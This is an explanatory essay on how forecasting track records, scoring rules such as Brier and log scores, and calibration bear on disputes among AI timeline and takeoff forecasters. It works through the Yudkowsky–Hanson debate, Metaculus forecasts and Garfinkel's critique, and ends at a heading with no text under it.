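# Track records as evidence in disputes among AI forecasters

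## What is a forecasting track record, and how is one scored?

A forecasting track record is a forecaster's past predictions compared with what happened. Weather services have long kept such records. In artificial intelligence (AI), people cite track records mostly in arguments about AI timelines, the probabilities a person gives for when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People also cite them in arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some researchers expect takeoff to be gradual, and others expect it to be abrupt.

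Timelines differ a great deal even among people who follow the field for a living. Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a conversation Patel published two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040, meaning he thinks it is as likely to happen before then as after.

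Erdil traced most of the gap to one technical question. If AI systems do AI research with a fixed stock of chips and data, will each improvement make the next one easier for many orders of magnitude, or will the process stall early? A reader outside the field has little hope of settling that, and so asks the seemingly easier question of which of these people has been right before.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treated this as a general problem in philosophy: how can a novice, without becoming an expert, choose between two experts who contradict each other? He thought past track records may be the best evidence available. A novice can check some of an expert's old answers without sharing the expertise, because a statement that only specialists can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. In the year 2000, only a specialist could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse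 on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there can look up and see. A novice who sees someone get many such statements right in advance can infer that the person has relevant knowledge, without acquiring that knowledge.

Goldman did not think this would help often. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to look up the expert witnesses' past records. His examples of success also involve questions with so many possible answers that a lucky guess is very unlikely, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will cure a patient. Many AI forecasts concern yes-or-no events, on which a guesser can do quite well, so counting correct forecasts is not enough.

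### The people in the dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. He expects an abrupt takeoff, which he thinks will be catastrophic if it comes before anyone knows how to control such systems. His longest-standing opponent is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who expects progress to come from many small advances spread across the economy. The trading firm Jane Street hosted their debate on this question in 2011, according to a sponsor's note in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026).

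Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led work at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions. For years he argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be gradual. Gradual does not mean distant, though: in an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The day after it came out, Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that Christiano's words "carry considerable weight" because of his reputation and his former government post. This is partly deference, which means adopting an estimate because of who gave it and not because of the argument. (Häggström did go through the argument too.)

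Daniel Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and was lead author of its scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026 he joined Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in forecasting, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. It isn't obvious which forecasts belong on his record. His colleague Eli Lifland, interviewed in AXRP's *50* (2026), recalled that the scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they published.

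Matthew Barnett worked at the research group Epoch AI and then co-founded the company Mechanize. He has offered public bets on AI progress and written critically about how well older predictions by Yudkowsky and his colleagues have held up.

### From a claim to a question

A prediction can't be scored until someone says what would make it true. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people at most mental work. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich gave no definition, so it is unclear what he will grade the prediction against a year from now.

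The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, and running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panel agree that such a system exists. Rules like these, called resolution criteria, still leave room for judgement (here, a vote), but they let people who disagree about the future agree on what they are predicting.

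The institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for that event, assuming it happens before 2100. Superforecasters, people with a proven record in scored forecasting tournaments, said 2047. Both groups answered in April and May 2026. Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 each refer to a different event, so they can't be compared directly with these dates or with each other.

Many predictions that people count as part of their record never had resolution criteria. Todd (2026) separates such predictions from formal forecasts when grading Todd's own record in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd's March 2025 essay gave some figures for where existing trends would lead. Todd noted that these "weren't formal forecasts" and judged about three to be on track and three or four too slow. Later in 2025, Todd also made formal forecasts on fixed questions for the Forecasting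 Research Institute's panel, and readers can check the grading of those.

### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecaster's stated probability and the outcome into a number. Forecasts need one because a forecast of "80%" is not simply right or wrong once the outcome is known. Two scoring rules are in common use.

The Brier score is the average, over all the questions, of

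(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast that comes true scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one that fails scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

The log score is

ln(probability given to what actually happened)

and higher is better, with zero as the maximum. An 80% forecast that comes true scores ln 0.8 = −0.22. If it fails, the forecaster had given 20% to what happened, and the score is ln 0.2 = −1.61.

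| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | either | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 80% | happens | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 80% | does not happen | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 99% | happens | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 99% | does not happen | 0.98 | −4.61 |

The rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. No single forecast can have a Brier score worse than 1, but the log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains.

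In one real case, Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class by December 2027. An AI solved one in September 2026. His forecast has a Brier score of 0.86 and a log score of −2.66, both much worse than a 50% forecast would have received. A single bad score does not show that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen.

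Forecasters also change their minds, sometimes within months, as Patel did. Metaculus accounts for this by averaging scores over time, weighting each forecast by how long it stood. Someone who says 10% for four years and 95% in the last week is graded mostly on the 10%.

### Why honesty pays under these rules

Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct outcome would be simpler, but it would reward them for exaggerating. Metaculus illustrates this with a fair die, which has about a 17% chance of rolling a six. Under the simpler rule, a forecaster who says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80.

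A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score passes this test, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but announces q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only q, and the right-hand side is smallest when q = p. The expected log score is also best when q = p. A forecaster who believes 80% and reports 80% can expect an average log score of −0.50. Reporting 99% to sound decisive lowers that to −0.93.

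The same algebra applies to accuracy as well as honesty. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes on the statistician Cosma Shalizi's website, gives the example of two people forecasting a long series of similar events. Alice has the right probability and Babur has the wrong one. In the formula, p is now the true frequency and q is each forecaster's sincere belief, so in the long run Babur's average score is worse than Alice's by (q − p)².

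All this assumes the forecaster expects to be scored. A commentator whose audience remembers only the correct forecasts has an incentive to exaggerate.

### Calibration is not the same as skill

A forecaster is calibrated when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is good, but a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing.

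Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, of which 50 resolve yes. The first gives every question a 50% chance of resolving yes. Half of them do, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. The second gives 90% to 50 of the questions, of which 45 resolve yes, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 resolve yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a lower Brier score of 0.09 because the forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, which the first forecaster's do not.

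A calibrated forecaster can also get a poor-looking score because the questions are hard. No forecaster can avoid the p(1 − p) term in the formula above, which is 0.25 for a true toss-up. Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus made this argument when a critic called the platform's AI forecasts "near chance". The community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. They replied that a perfectly calibrated forecaster does worse than that, on average, on any question whose probability lies between 30% and 70%. In their simulation, a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

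That is a fair defence of the community's calibration, but it doesn't establish skill. As evidence of skill, they compared 0.207 with the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. But 0.25 is easy to beat. If, say, 30% of the questions had resolved yes, a forecaster who answered 30% to all of them would have scored 0.21 without reading any of them.

### Bits of evidence

Once two people have given probabilities for the same event, there is a direct way to say how far the outcome should shift an onlooker from one to the other. If forecaster A gave probability a to what happened and forecaster B gave it b, the onlooker multiplies the odds in favour of A's view by a/b. A doubling of the odds is called one bit of evidence, so the outcome is worth

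log₂(a/b)

bits to A. A negative number favours B.

Kokotajlo and Erdil gave Patel probabilities that can be used in this formula. Kokotajlo puts more than 50% on AI that outdoes every human expert before 2029, and Erdil puts about 20% on it. If it happens, the odds shift towards Kokotajlo by a factor of at least 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, or 1.3 bits. If it does not, they shift towards Erdil by at least 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, or 0.7 bits. Neither result would come close to settling who is the better forecaster for an onlooker who started with a firm opinion. Kokotajlo's forecast also assumes that nobody substantially slows the AI companies down, which complicates the comparison.

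The amounts can differ greatly between outcomes. In early 2022 Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If Yudkowsky's figure is taken as exactly 16%, a gold medal would favor him by one bit (16/8 = 2), while no medal would favor Christiano by only 0.13 bits (92/84 = 1.10). A reader commenting on *imo challenge bet with eliezer* got 1.08 instead of 1.10 for the second case by treating the bits as money the two men staked at odds of 9 to 1. The figures differ slightly because a wager's payout depends on the agreed odds, while the ratio of probabilities does not.

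The difference between two forecasters' base-2 log scores is the number of bits separating them, and these bits add up over a series of independent questions. Metaculus publishes a "Baseline score" that works this way, comparing a forecaster with an imaginary rival who always says 50%. An 80% forecast scores +68 (0.68 bits multiplied by 100) if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't.

### Scores need a rival on the same questions

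One drawback of comparing raw scores, according to *Scoring Rules*, is that other people may have picked easier questions. A Brier score of 0.05 would be remarkable for forecasts of next year's AI research but not for forecasts of rain in a desert. One remedy is to score everyone relative to the others who answered. Metaculus's "Peer score" takes the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so the scores on any question sum to zero.

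Even relative scores can mislead when people answer different sets of questions. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* describes a bot in a 2024 tournament for forecasting programs that ranked 40th among the bots but first in a direct comparison with a team of professional human forecasters. This was partly because of one question about a K-pop award. The bot gave 1% to an outcome that happened, where the median bot gave 62%, and it lost 383 points. The professionals had not answered that question, so it did not count in the comparison. Metaculus therefore compares two forecasters only on questions that both answered. It also recommends choosing the method before any results come in, because afterwards one can usually find a method that favours the preferred side.

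The opponents in the timelines dispute rarely make forecasts that are easy to score against each other. At the end of their conversation, Patel asked Kokotajlo and Erdil what they expected from 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions come true and superintelligence doesn't arrive, the result would seem to favor Erdil, but nobody could say how strongly without knowing what probability Kokotajlo would have given to the laundry-folding robots.

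## Does having been right in hindsight count?

Much of what people cite as a track record in this dispute is remarks from essays and arguments, with no probability attached. Yudkowsky has made the best-known claims of this kind. In late 2021, in a long written conversation with Christiano about takeoff, he said he "came off better than Robin Hanson" in the debate he and Hanson began in 2008, judging by what has happened since. He added that his early view of how much AGI would matter had held up better than the views of others in the effective altruism movement at the time. He also wrote that the sort of person who believes *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano's 2018 essay in favour of a gradual takeoff, is the sort who believed Hanson in 2008 and then "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3".

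In spring 2022, forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus had just brought their predicted dates for AI forward by several years. Yudkowsky claimed that they were slowly moving in a direction he had taken six years earlier.

### Who was surprised by AlphaGo and GPT-3?

Christiano answered that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's, and that AlphaGo was "very unsurprising". But he argued that nobody can tell whose expectations had been wrong unless both people state predictions in advance. Otherwise, each would keep saying after every advance that it looked like evidence for his own view. He offered to bet on any question Yudkowsky liked.

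Yudkowsky held Christiano to the same standard. He replied that it isn't enough to say afterwards that GPT-3 was no surprise, and that it matters to say so publicly beforehand. On this basis he credited Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, who had predicted that simply making networks bigger would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also credited Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had said he could conquer Go and then did. Yudkowsky gets no credit for AlphaGo under this rule. He claimed that it surprised Hanson's followers, which may be true, but he has written that he wouldn't have predicted it either, and that he lost money betting against the speed of its improvement.

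His better argument was that once people know the outcome, they can nearly always find some quantity that rose smoothly throughout. The playing strength of DeepMind's own Go programs between 2014 and 2018 might well look smooth on a graph. But that graph would cover only four years at one company, out of half a century of computer Go, and hardly anyone outside the company could have drawn it at the time. A gradualist who produces it in 2021 hasn't shown that gradualists foresaw AlphaGo.

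This is a fair complaint, but hindsight also helps anyone who expects trends to break. Yudkowsky said that a trend might continue or might not, so neither outcome could prove him wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives each year a 50% chance of a dramatic break in a trend and another gives it 10%. (These numbers are invented, since neither man had supplied any.) A year with a break favours the first forecaster by 2.3 bits, because 0.5/0.1 = 5. A quiet year favours the second by 0.85 bits, because 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Three quiet years therefore outweigh one year with a break like AlphaGo. But people remember AlphaGo, and few write about trends that continued, so a record compiled from memory will favour whoever expects more breaks.

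Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano write down what he expected over the next five years and take credit later, even if no one had disagreed. Christiano doubted this would achieve much. He said that his predictions all felt boring to him, and that he knew how to compare predictors but mostly didn't know what it meant to judge one alone.

### Jotto999's four demands

The following May, in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning that something bad is brewing in the markets, adds that nobody can know when recessions will come, and takes credit after every fall in share prices. Jotto999 argued that people who want prestige as forecasters must register their forecasts beforehand, word them clearly enough that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts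 to rule out luck or cherry-picking.

The comparison with the pundit is partly unfair. Recessions recur, so someone who always predicts one will eventually be right, whereas AI will reach a given level for the first time only once. Yudkowsky also conceded that his behaviour implied a median date for AGI "well before 2050", which could turn out wrong, though it is too imprecise to earn him much credit in the meantime. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. Jotto999 replied that people get better at putting numbers on their intuitions with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found in his forecasting research.

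In the comments, one reader recalled a remark of the kind that the four conditions exclude. At a party in March 2005, Yudkowsky had said that an AI beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards AGI. The reader counted this as a successful prediction because successes in the field came faster from around the time of AlphaGo. Jotto999 asked how anyone would score the degree to which AlphaGo had been "a sign of real progress". Yudkowsky had given no date or probability, and had not said that an AI would beat Go champions.

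Kokotajlo raised a different objection, that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a great forecasting record. He said such a claim would have deserved derision. Jotto999 accepted the point, struck out "claimed" and wrote "implied". Kokotajlo also distinguished between believing his forecasts were better and having a better track record, which the essay had conflated. He thought his AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast about AGI, but he would not say he had a better track record than Metaculus, because he had hardly any record at all. He thought it reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus over either him or Yudkowsky.

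### The 2008 debate, item by item

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is the best place to test a claim made in hindsight, because both men wrote a great deal at the time. Yudkowsky argued that AI would at some point "go FOOM", meaning that one project's system would improve itself over weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else in the world. Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, with no single project getting far ahead of the rest. He has defended this view using the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of lots of little things, with a few bigger ones once in a while.

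Neither the future Yudkowsky predicted nor the one Hanson predicted has arrived, so nobody can score their main disagreement, but people can score the side predictions each man made. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is the most thorough attempt. It covers about 700 pages of blog posts, a transcript of the 2011 debate and later summaries, and considers only predictions on which strong evidence had since come in. The reviewer used only this body of text to limit cherry-picking, and asked for each prediction whether a believer in Yudkowsky's view or in Hanson's would have been more surprised by what followed. Christiano made a shorter list in the comments under Jotto999's essay. The table combines the main items from both.

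| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI need a large store of hand-built knowledge? | No | Probably | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or emulated brains? | AI | Emulated brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| How far off is human-level AI? | Perhaps decades | Perhaps centuries | Yudkowsky |
| Will AIs easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes | Disputed |
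| Will improvements spread from one AI project to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson, with objections |
| Could a small team's AI overtake the world? | Yes | Very unlikely | Hanson |

The hand-built knowledge in the first row is Cyc, a database of facts about the world that people enter one by one as logical statements. Hanson admired it and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought it was almost empty, and suggested replacing every English word in it with a random string to see how much knowledge remained. Zack M. Davis, another commenter on Jotto999, picked out Hanson's most precise claim on the subject, that AI able to use Cyc should be feasible "well before" AI able to use "random human writings". Language models learned from random human writings and never needed Cyc. Hanson's written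 claim comes close to being a real forecast because anyone can check the order of the two events, though it gives no probability.

The second row is much weaker evidence than the first, though it looks just as decisive. Nobody has made an emulated brain, which would be a detailed scan of a human brain running on a computer, while AI has already solved a Millennium-class problem in mathematics. But Hanson had thought emulation only slightly more likely to come first. If that meant a 45% chance for AI, and Yudkowsky would have said 80%, the result favors Yudkowsky by 0.8 bits. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also treats it as a small update.

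Hanson's long timeline came from asking researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards human level in the past 20 years. An answer of 5% implies that the full distance takes 400 years, and 10% implies 200. Christiano thought this a terrible method and went back to check some of the answers. Melanie Mitchell had given 5% for reasoning by analogy. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind she used in her research, and it got nine right. Hanson has not given up on long timelines. According to *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he said in a more recent debate that AGI could take a hundred years, extrapolating from how quickly AI takes over human jobs. AI's progress on tests can differ from its progress in replacing workers, so the dispute could still narrow, though Hanson's older view that the current AI boom resembles earlier ones is hard to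 defend in 2026.

### The points against Yudkowsky

Christiano's main point on the other side was about the size of the winning team. As he recalled it, the debate was about whether a small group could quickly take over the world, and by 2022 AI projects cost billions of dollars and were still growing. He thought "9 people taking over the world" looked, if anything, less likely than it had in 2008. The question had become whether a $10 trillion company might grow explosively to $300 trillion, which he thought was an entirely different question.

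Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this exchange took place, disagreed. He said OpenAI had only about 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at the time of GPT-3, and he guessed that he and eight other smart people could build a cutting-edge system within a year or two. Christiano replied that GPT-2 had taken well under ten people and was nowhere near taking over the world. Ten months later Davis reported that OpenAI listed 290 contributors to GPT-4. Habryka called this "definitely counterevidence" and said he had already been moving away from his earlier view. This was one of the few times anyone in the argument changed his mind, and it happened because Habryka's claim was specific enough to be wrong. The companies that build the strongest models have since grown much larger, so this item has become clearer in Hanson's favour.

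Yudkowsky boldly guessed in the debate that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson on computing power. The researchers behind AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, succeeded largely because they ran it on graphics chips, and the computing power used for training doubled about every six months for most of the following decade. One reader objected that newer models were matching older ones ten times their size with a tenth of the training computation. This objection, which seems to favor the importance of algorithms, has grown stronger since.

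Yudkowsky counts the same history in his own favour. He has written that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was, because general abilities needed so little clever design and grew so quickly with more computing power. He admits that this happened without the self-improvement he had told Hanson would be necessary. The success of scaling can therefore be accurately described both as Hanson being right about hardware and as progress being faster and simpler than even Yudkowsky thought.

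The disputed row in the table has a similar problem. The reviewer gave it to Hanson because most AI systems now share one basic design, and because people can, for example, average the internal settings of two related image generators and get a sensible blend. Two readers gave it to Yudkowsky because companies mostly train each new language model from scratch and throw the old one away. A third replied that averaging also works for language models if they share the early part of their training. These people disagree mostly about what "exchanging cognitive content" meant in 2008, which no one settled at the time, rather than about how the technology works.

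Christiano also counted against Yudkowsky an argument that looks better now than it did then, at least in mathematics. Yudkowsky had long argued that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds, so AI would cross it quickly. Christiano thought this was faring poorly, because AI systems were spending a long time between mediocre and excellent. That was a reasonable view of mathematics in early 2022, when OpenAI's theorem prover could handle many high-school competition problems. The Millennium-class problem followed less than five years later. That is far slower than a FOOM, which would take weeks or hours, but much faster than the decades researchers needed to reach high-school level.

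### Adding up the ledger

Without the disputed row, Yudkowsky and Hanson have three points each. A reader who thinks the date of AGI was the most important thing to get right could double that row, which would put Yudkowsky ahead by four to three. Hanson would lead by the same margin if the reader instead doubled the row on a small team overtaking the world, on the view that this was the subject of the debate. That is more plausibly what the two men were arguing about, but Yudkowsky's boast was about the debate as a whole.

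People who have read the debate closely divide in this way. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson a little ahead, but says other weights would give anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. Christiano, despite his own dispute with Yudkowsky, thought that neither man clearly had the upper hand but that Yudkowsky's 2008 view was better overall. Kokotajlo agreed that the verdict depends on how heavily one weighs each man's successes.

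Another reason not to trust the totals is that the six rows are not independent, and may amount to only one or two real observations. One development, the success of large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, made Cyc irrelevant, brought human-level AI closer, standardised the designs, drove up spending on computing power and made the teams bigger. Neither man foresaw it in 2008, but anyone who had would have got most of the table right.

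The reviewer's test also depends heavily on the judge. Asking which man would have been more surprised is an informal way of asking what probability each would have given to the outcome, but the judge has to estimate both probabilities already knowing what happened. Davis, who thought Hanson's Cyc prediction had clearly failed, made a similar point about the whole exercise, saying that explaining why your own view is "less surprised" by events is not much harder than explaining why you held it in the first place.

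### Did Yudkowsky predict the Metaculus shift?

The claim about Metaculus is narrower. On 18 April 2022, after the community's median date on a question about an early form of general AI had moved about five years closer, Yudkowsky publicly asked whether Metaculus should instead predict where its median would be three years later. In May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could play video games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm, and the median moved closer by about another five years. Yudkowsky then posted that he hadn't updated at all.

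When Jotto999 criticised these posts, Yudkowsky answered that the first had implicitly predicted another shift within three years. The shift came in one month, and he claimed this as "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one".

Eli Tyre, a commenter who took no side on whether such remarks belong in a record, pointed out that if the median had stayed put for three years, Yudkowsky could have said he had only been asking a question. More likely, everyone would have forgotten the post. Either way, the failure would not have counted against him, so a record of such predictions would show only successes.

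Another commenter, artifex, argued that the prediction would have been unimpressive even if Yudkowsky had spelled it out, because the median jumps around so much. To make the point, artifex gave an 80% chance that at some time in the next three years the date on Metaculus's general AI question would get at least five years closer, and an 85% chance that it would get at least five years more distant. Both happened. The community's date was at one point 28 June 2036 in July 2022 and 30 July 2043 in September. When artifex reported back, it was 13 March 2038.

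If an ordinary forecaster would have given 80% to a five-year shortening, someone who had been certain of it gains only log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.3 bits, over that forecaster. The dates above also don't show a steady move towards Yudkowsky's view, since the last median is almost two years later than the first.

Yudkowsky's sarcasm rested on a sound principle. Anyone who expects to favor an earlier date next year should adopt it today, so a good forecaster's estimates shouldn't drift in a direction that others can foresee. Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky was right to apply this to Gato, which had only combined components that researchers had already published. artifex granted that some of the movement on Metaculus is predictable, but blamed this on unpaid volunteers having too many questions to keep up to date. To show that they could do better, a critic would have to predict the direction many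 times in advance and count the times when the median went the other way.

The forecasters' reasons for moving were also less naive than Yudkowsky made them sound. David Johnston said he had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to build one system for both language tasks and games, as the resolution criteria required. Gato was such a system. Johnston's forecast had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026. Gato was partly news about what researchers were choosing to build, and someone could have been entirely right about how fast AI was improving without knowing what researchers would choose to build.

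### What unscored foresight is worth

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that Jotto999's standard would exclude most of what people know about each other's judgement. His example was Linus Pauling, who did great work in chemistry and later made bad arguments for enormous doses of vitamin C. Someone deciding whether to believe Pauling about a new question would want to know about both, and it would be odd to leave them out of his track record because neither is a list of probabilities.

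Bensinger also thought critics applied the rule to only one side. Jotto999 had shared Ben Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's past errors, which were no easier to score than his successes. Jotto999 replied that if someone implies he has been anticipating things well, other people may point to statements of his that look wrong, whether or not they can be scored. He conceded that unscored statements carry some information, but ranked bets above such statements and Metaculus-style forecasts above bets.

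The remaining disagreement is about how much weight track records deserve. Bensinger guessed that if every influential person in the field had made a hundred forecasts about narrow AI benchmarks over the previous decade, those forecasts would supply 1% to 10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on AGI to trust. The rest would come from their arguments and everything else they had said and done. He said he would change his mind if somebody predicted progress in machine learning extremely well for years. He allowed that someone else might know how to do this for narrow AI, but he and Yudkowsky were fairly sure that they themselves did not, so they expected to learn little from trying.

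Bensinger is right that ordinary life runs on evidence of this sort, and a vague success can still justify a small update. But Pauling's case is easier to judge than Yudkowsky's. Other chemists tested Pauling's results, and he did not get to choose decades later which of his papers to bring up. A listener who hears a few remarks picked out of millions of words can't tell how many others were wrong. Bensinger himself endorsed a list of principles in which another participant, Elizabeth van Nostrand, defended models too general to yield precise predictions. For example, an investor may correctly see that a share is overpriced without knowing when the price will fall. But in the same list, she described taking credit for "whatever happens to happen" after a vague prediction as a misallocation.

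Yudkowsky's most impressive prediction is probably his broadest, that AI would become one of the most important subjects in the world. He said so publicly when few people agreed, and built his career on it. Kokotajlo recalls opinions around him ranging from AGI never happening, or never mattering, to AGI being 50 to 100 years away. The prediction is good evidence that Yudkowsky can spot an important subject early. But it doesn't favor him over Hanson, who in 2008 also thought machine intelligence would be extremely important and would probably arrive within the century. It also has little bearing on whether takeoff will be sudden, which is what Christiano disputes.

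A commenter named Donald Hobson offered an example that is harder for the other side, a person in 1970 who says that future technical progress will be more in computers than in rockets. That person was plainly right, but any single question meant to capture the claim could resolve the wrong way on a technicality. Jotto999 proposed asking several questions at once. The person could have forecast the shares of the economy devoted to computing and to rockets, how many people would own a computer and how many would have flown in a rocket, and how far the costs of a calculation and of lifting a kilogram into space would each fall. None of these matches the original claim exactly, but someone who did well on all of them would have earned the credit. Hanson and Yudkowsky could have drawn up a similar set in 2008, with questions about team sizes, training costs and how quickly rivals would copy each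 other's advances.

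## How much should a mixed record lower trust in a forecaster?

Critics can compile lists of old remarks as easily as admirers can. In spring 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and that people could hope only to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that readers were accepting this estimate out of deference. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that nobody should defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he did not claim to have a good track record himself. He estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percentage chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century.

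He gave six examples, which he labeled "cherry-picked" in the heading, and considered two of them fairly clear failures. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it would probably lead to human extinction unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His institute was also developing a programming language called Flare for this purpose, and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

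Three more of Garfinkel's examples concern disputes that are still open. He thought Yudkowsky had been far too confident in the 2008 debate with Hanson, and that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s did not justify the roughly 50% chance of doom he gave at the time. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky later relied too heavily on theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AIs would behave, though after the discussion Garfinkel said he might drop that example. Finally, he complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

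Only two of the six are predictions that have plainly failed, and Yudkowsky made both by his early twenties. Habryka pressed this point when Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic, seemingly overconfident prediction "at each stage of his career", since the best evidence all came from one stage.

### Do beliefs held at twenty count?

In the comments under Garfinkel's post, Habryka compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's school essays. At school, he had believed that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel replied that picking up an opinion from other people is different from reaching one after long thought and then founding an organisation to act on it. He also found it relevant that the old belief was so similar to the present one, since both times Yudkowsky was far more confident than almost anyone else that a new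 technology would soon kill everybody.

Bensinger drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He thought better of a young person who acts on an unusual belief than of one who holds it just as confidently and does nothing about it.

Garfinkel is right that very few twenty-year-olds found an institute to prevent extinction, but the strength of this evidence depends on how much more often people who go on to be overconfident do it than people who go on to be reliable. If one in 1,000 of the first group do it and one in 2,000 of the second, the episode is only one bit of evidence for overconfidence. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) Failed predictions of extinction are also unusual evidence, because nobody would survive to credit a correct one. Yudkowsky's guess about nanotechnology is easier to grade than his fear of it, because the technology did not arrive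 by the date he gave.

Habryka also pointed out that Yudkowsky has often disowned his early writing. Another commenter answered that disowning an opinion doesn't remove a bad prediction from the record. It doesn't, but a forecaster who has found out what went wrong is less likely to repeat the mistake. Garfinkel had looked for a passage where Yudkowsky explained what the nanotechnology episode had taught him about forecasting, but hadn't found one. Habryka offered an old passage that he read as admitting that the young Yudkowsky had known nothing about cognitive biases or about putting probability distributions on things. If that was the lesson, Yudkowsky had only partly applied it, because in 2022 he still declined to put probabilities on dates for AGI.

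### Is a mixed record the price of originality?

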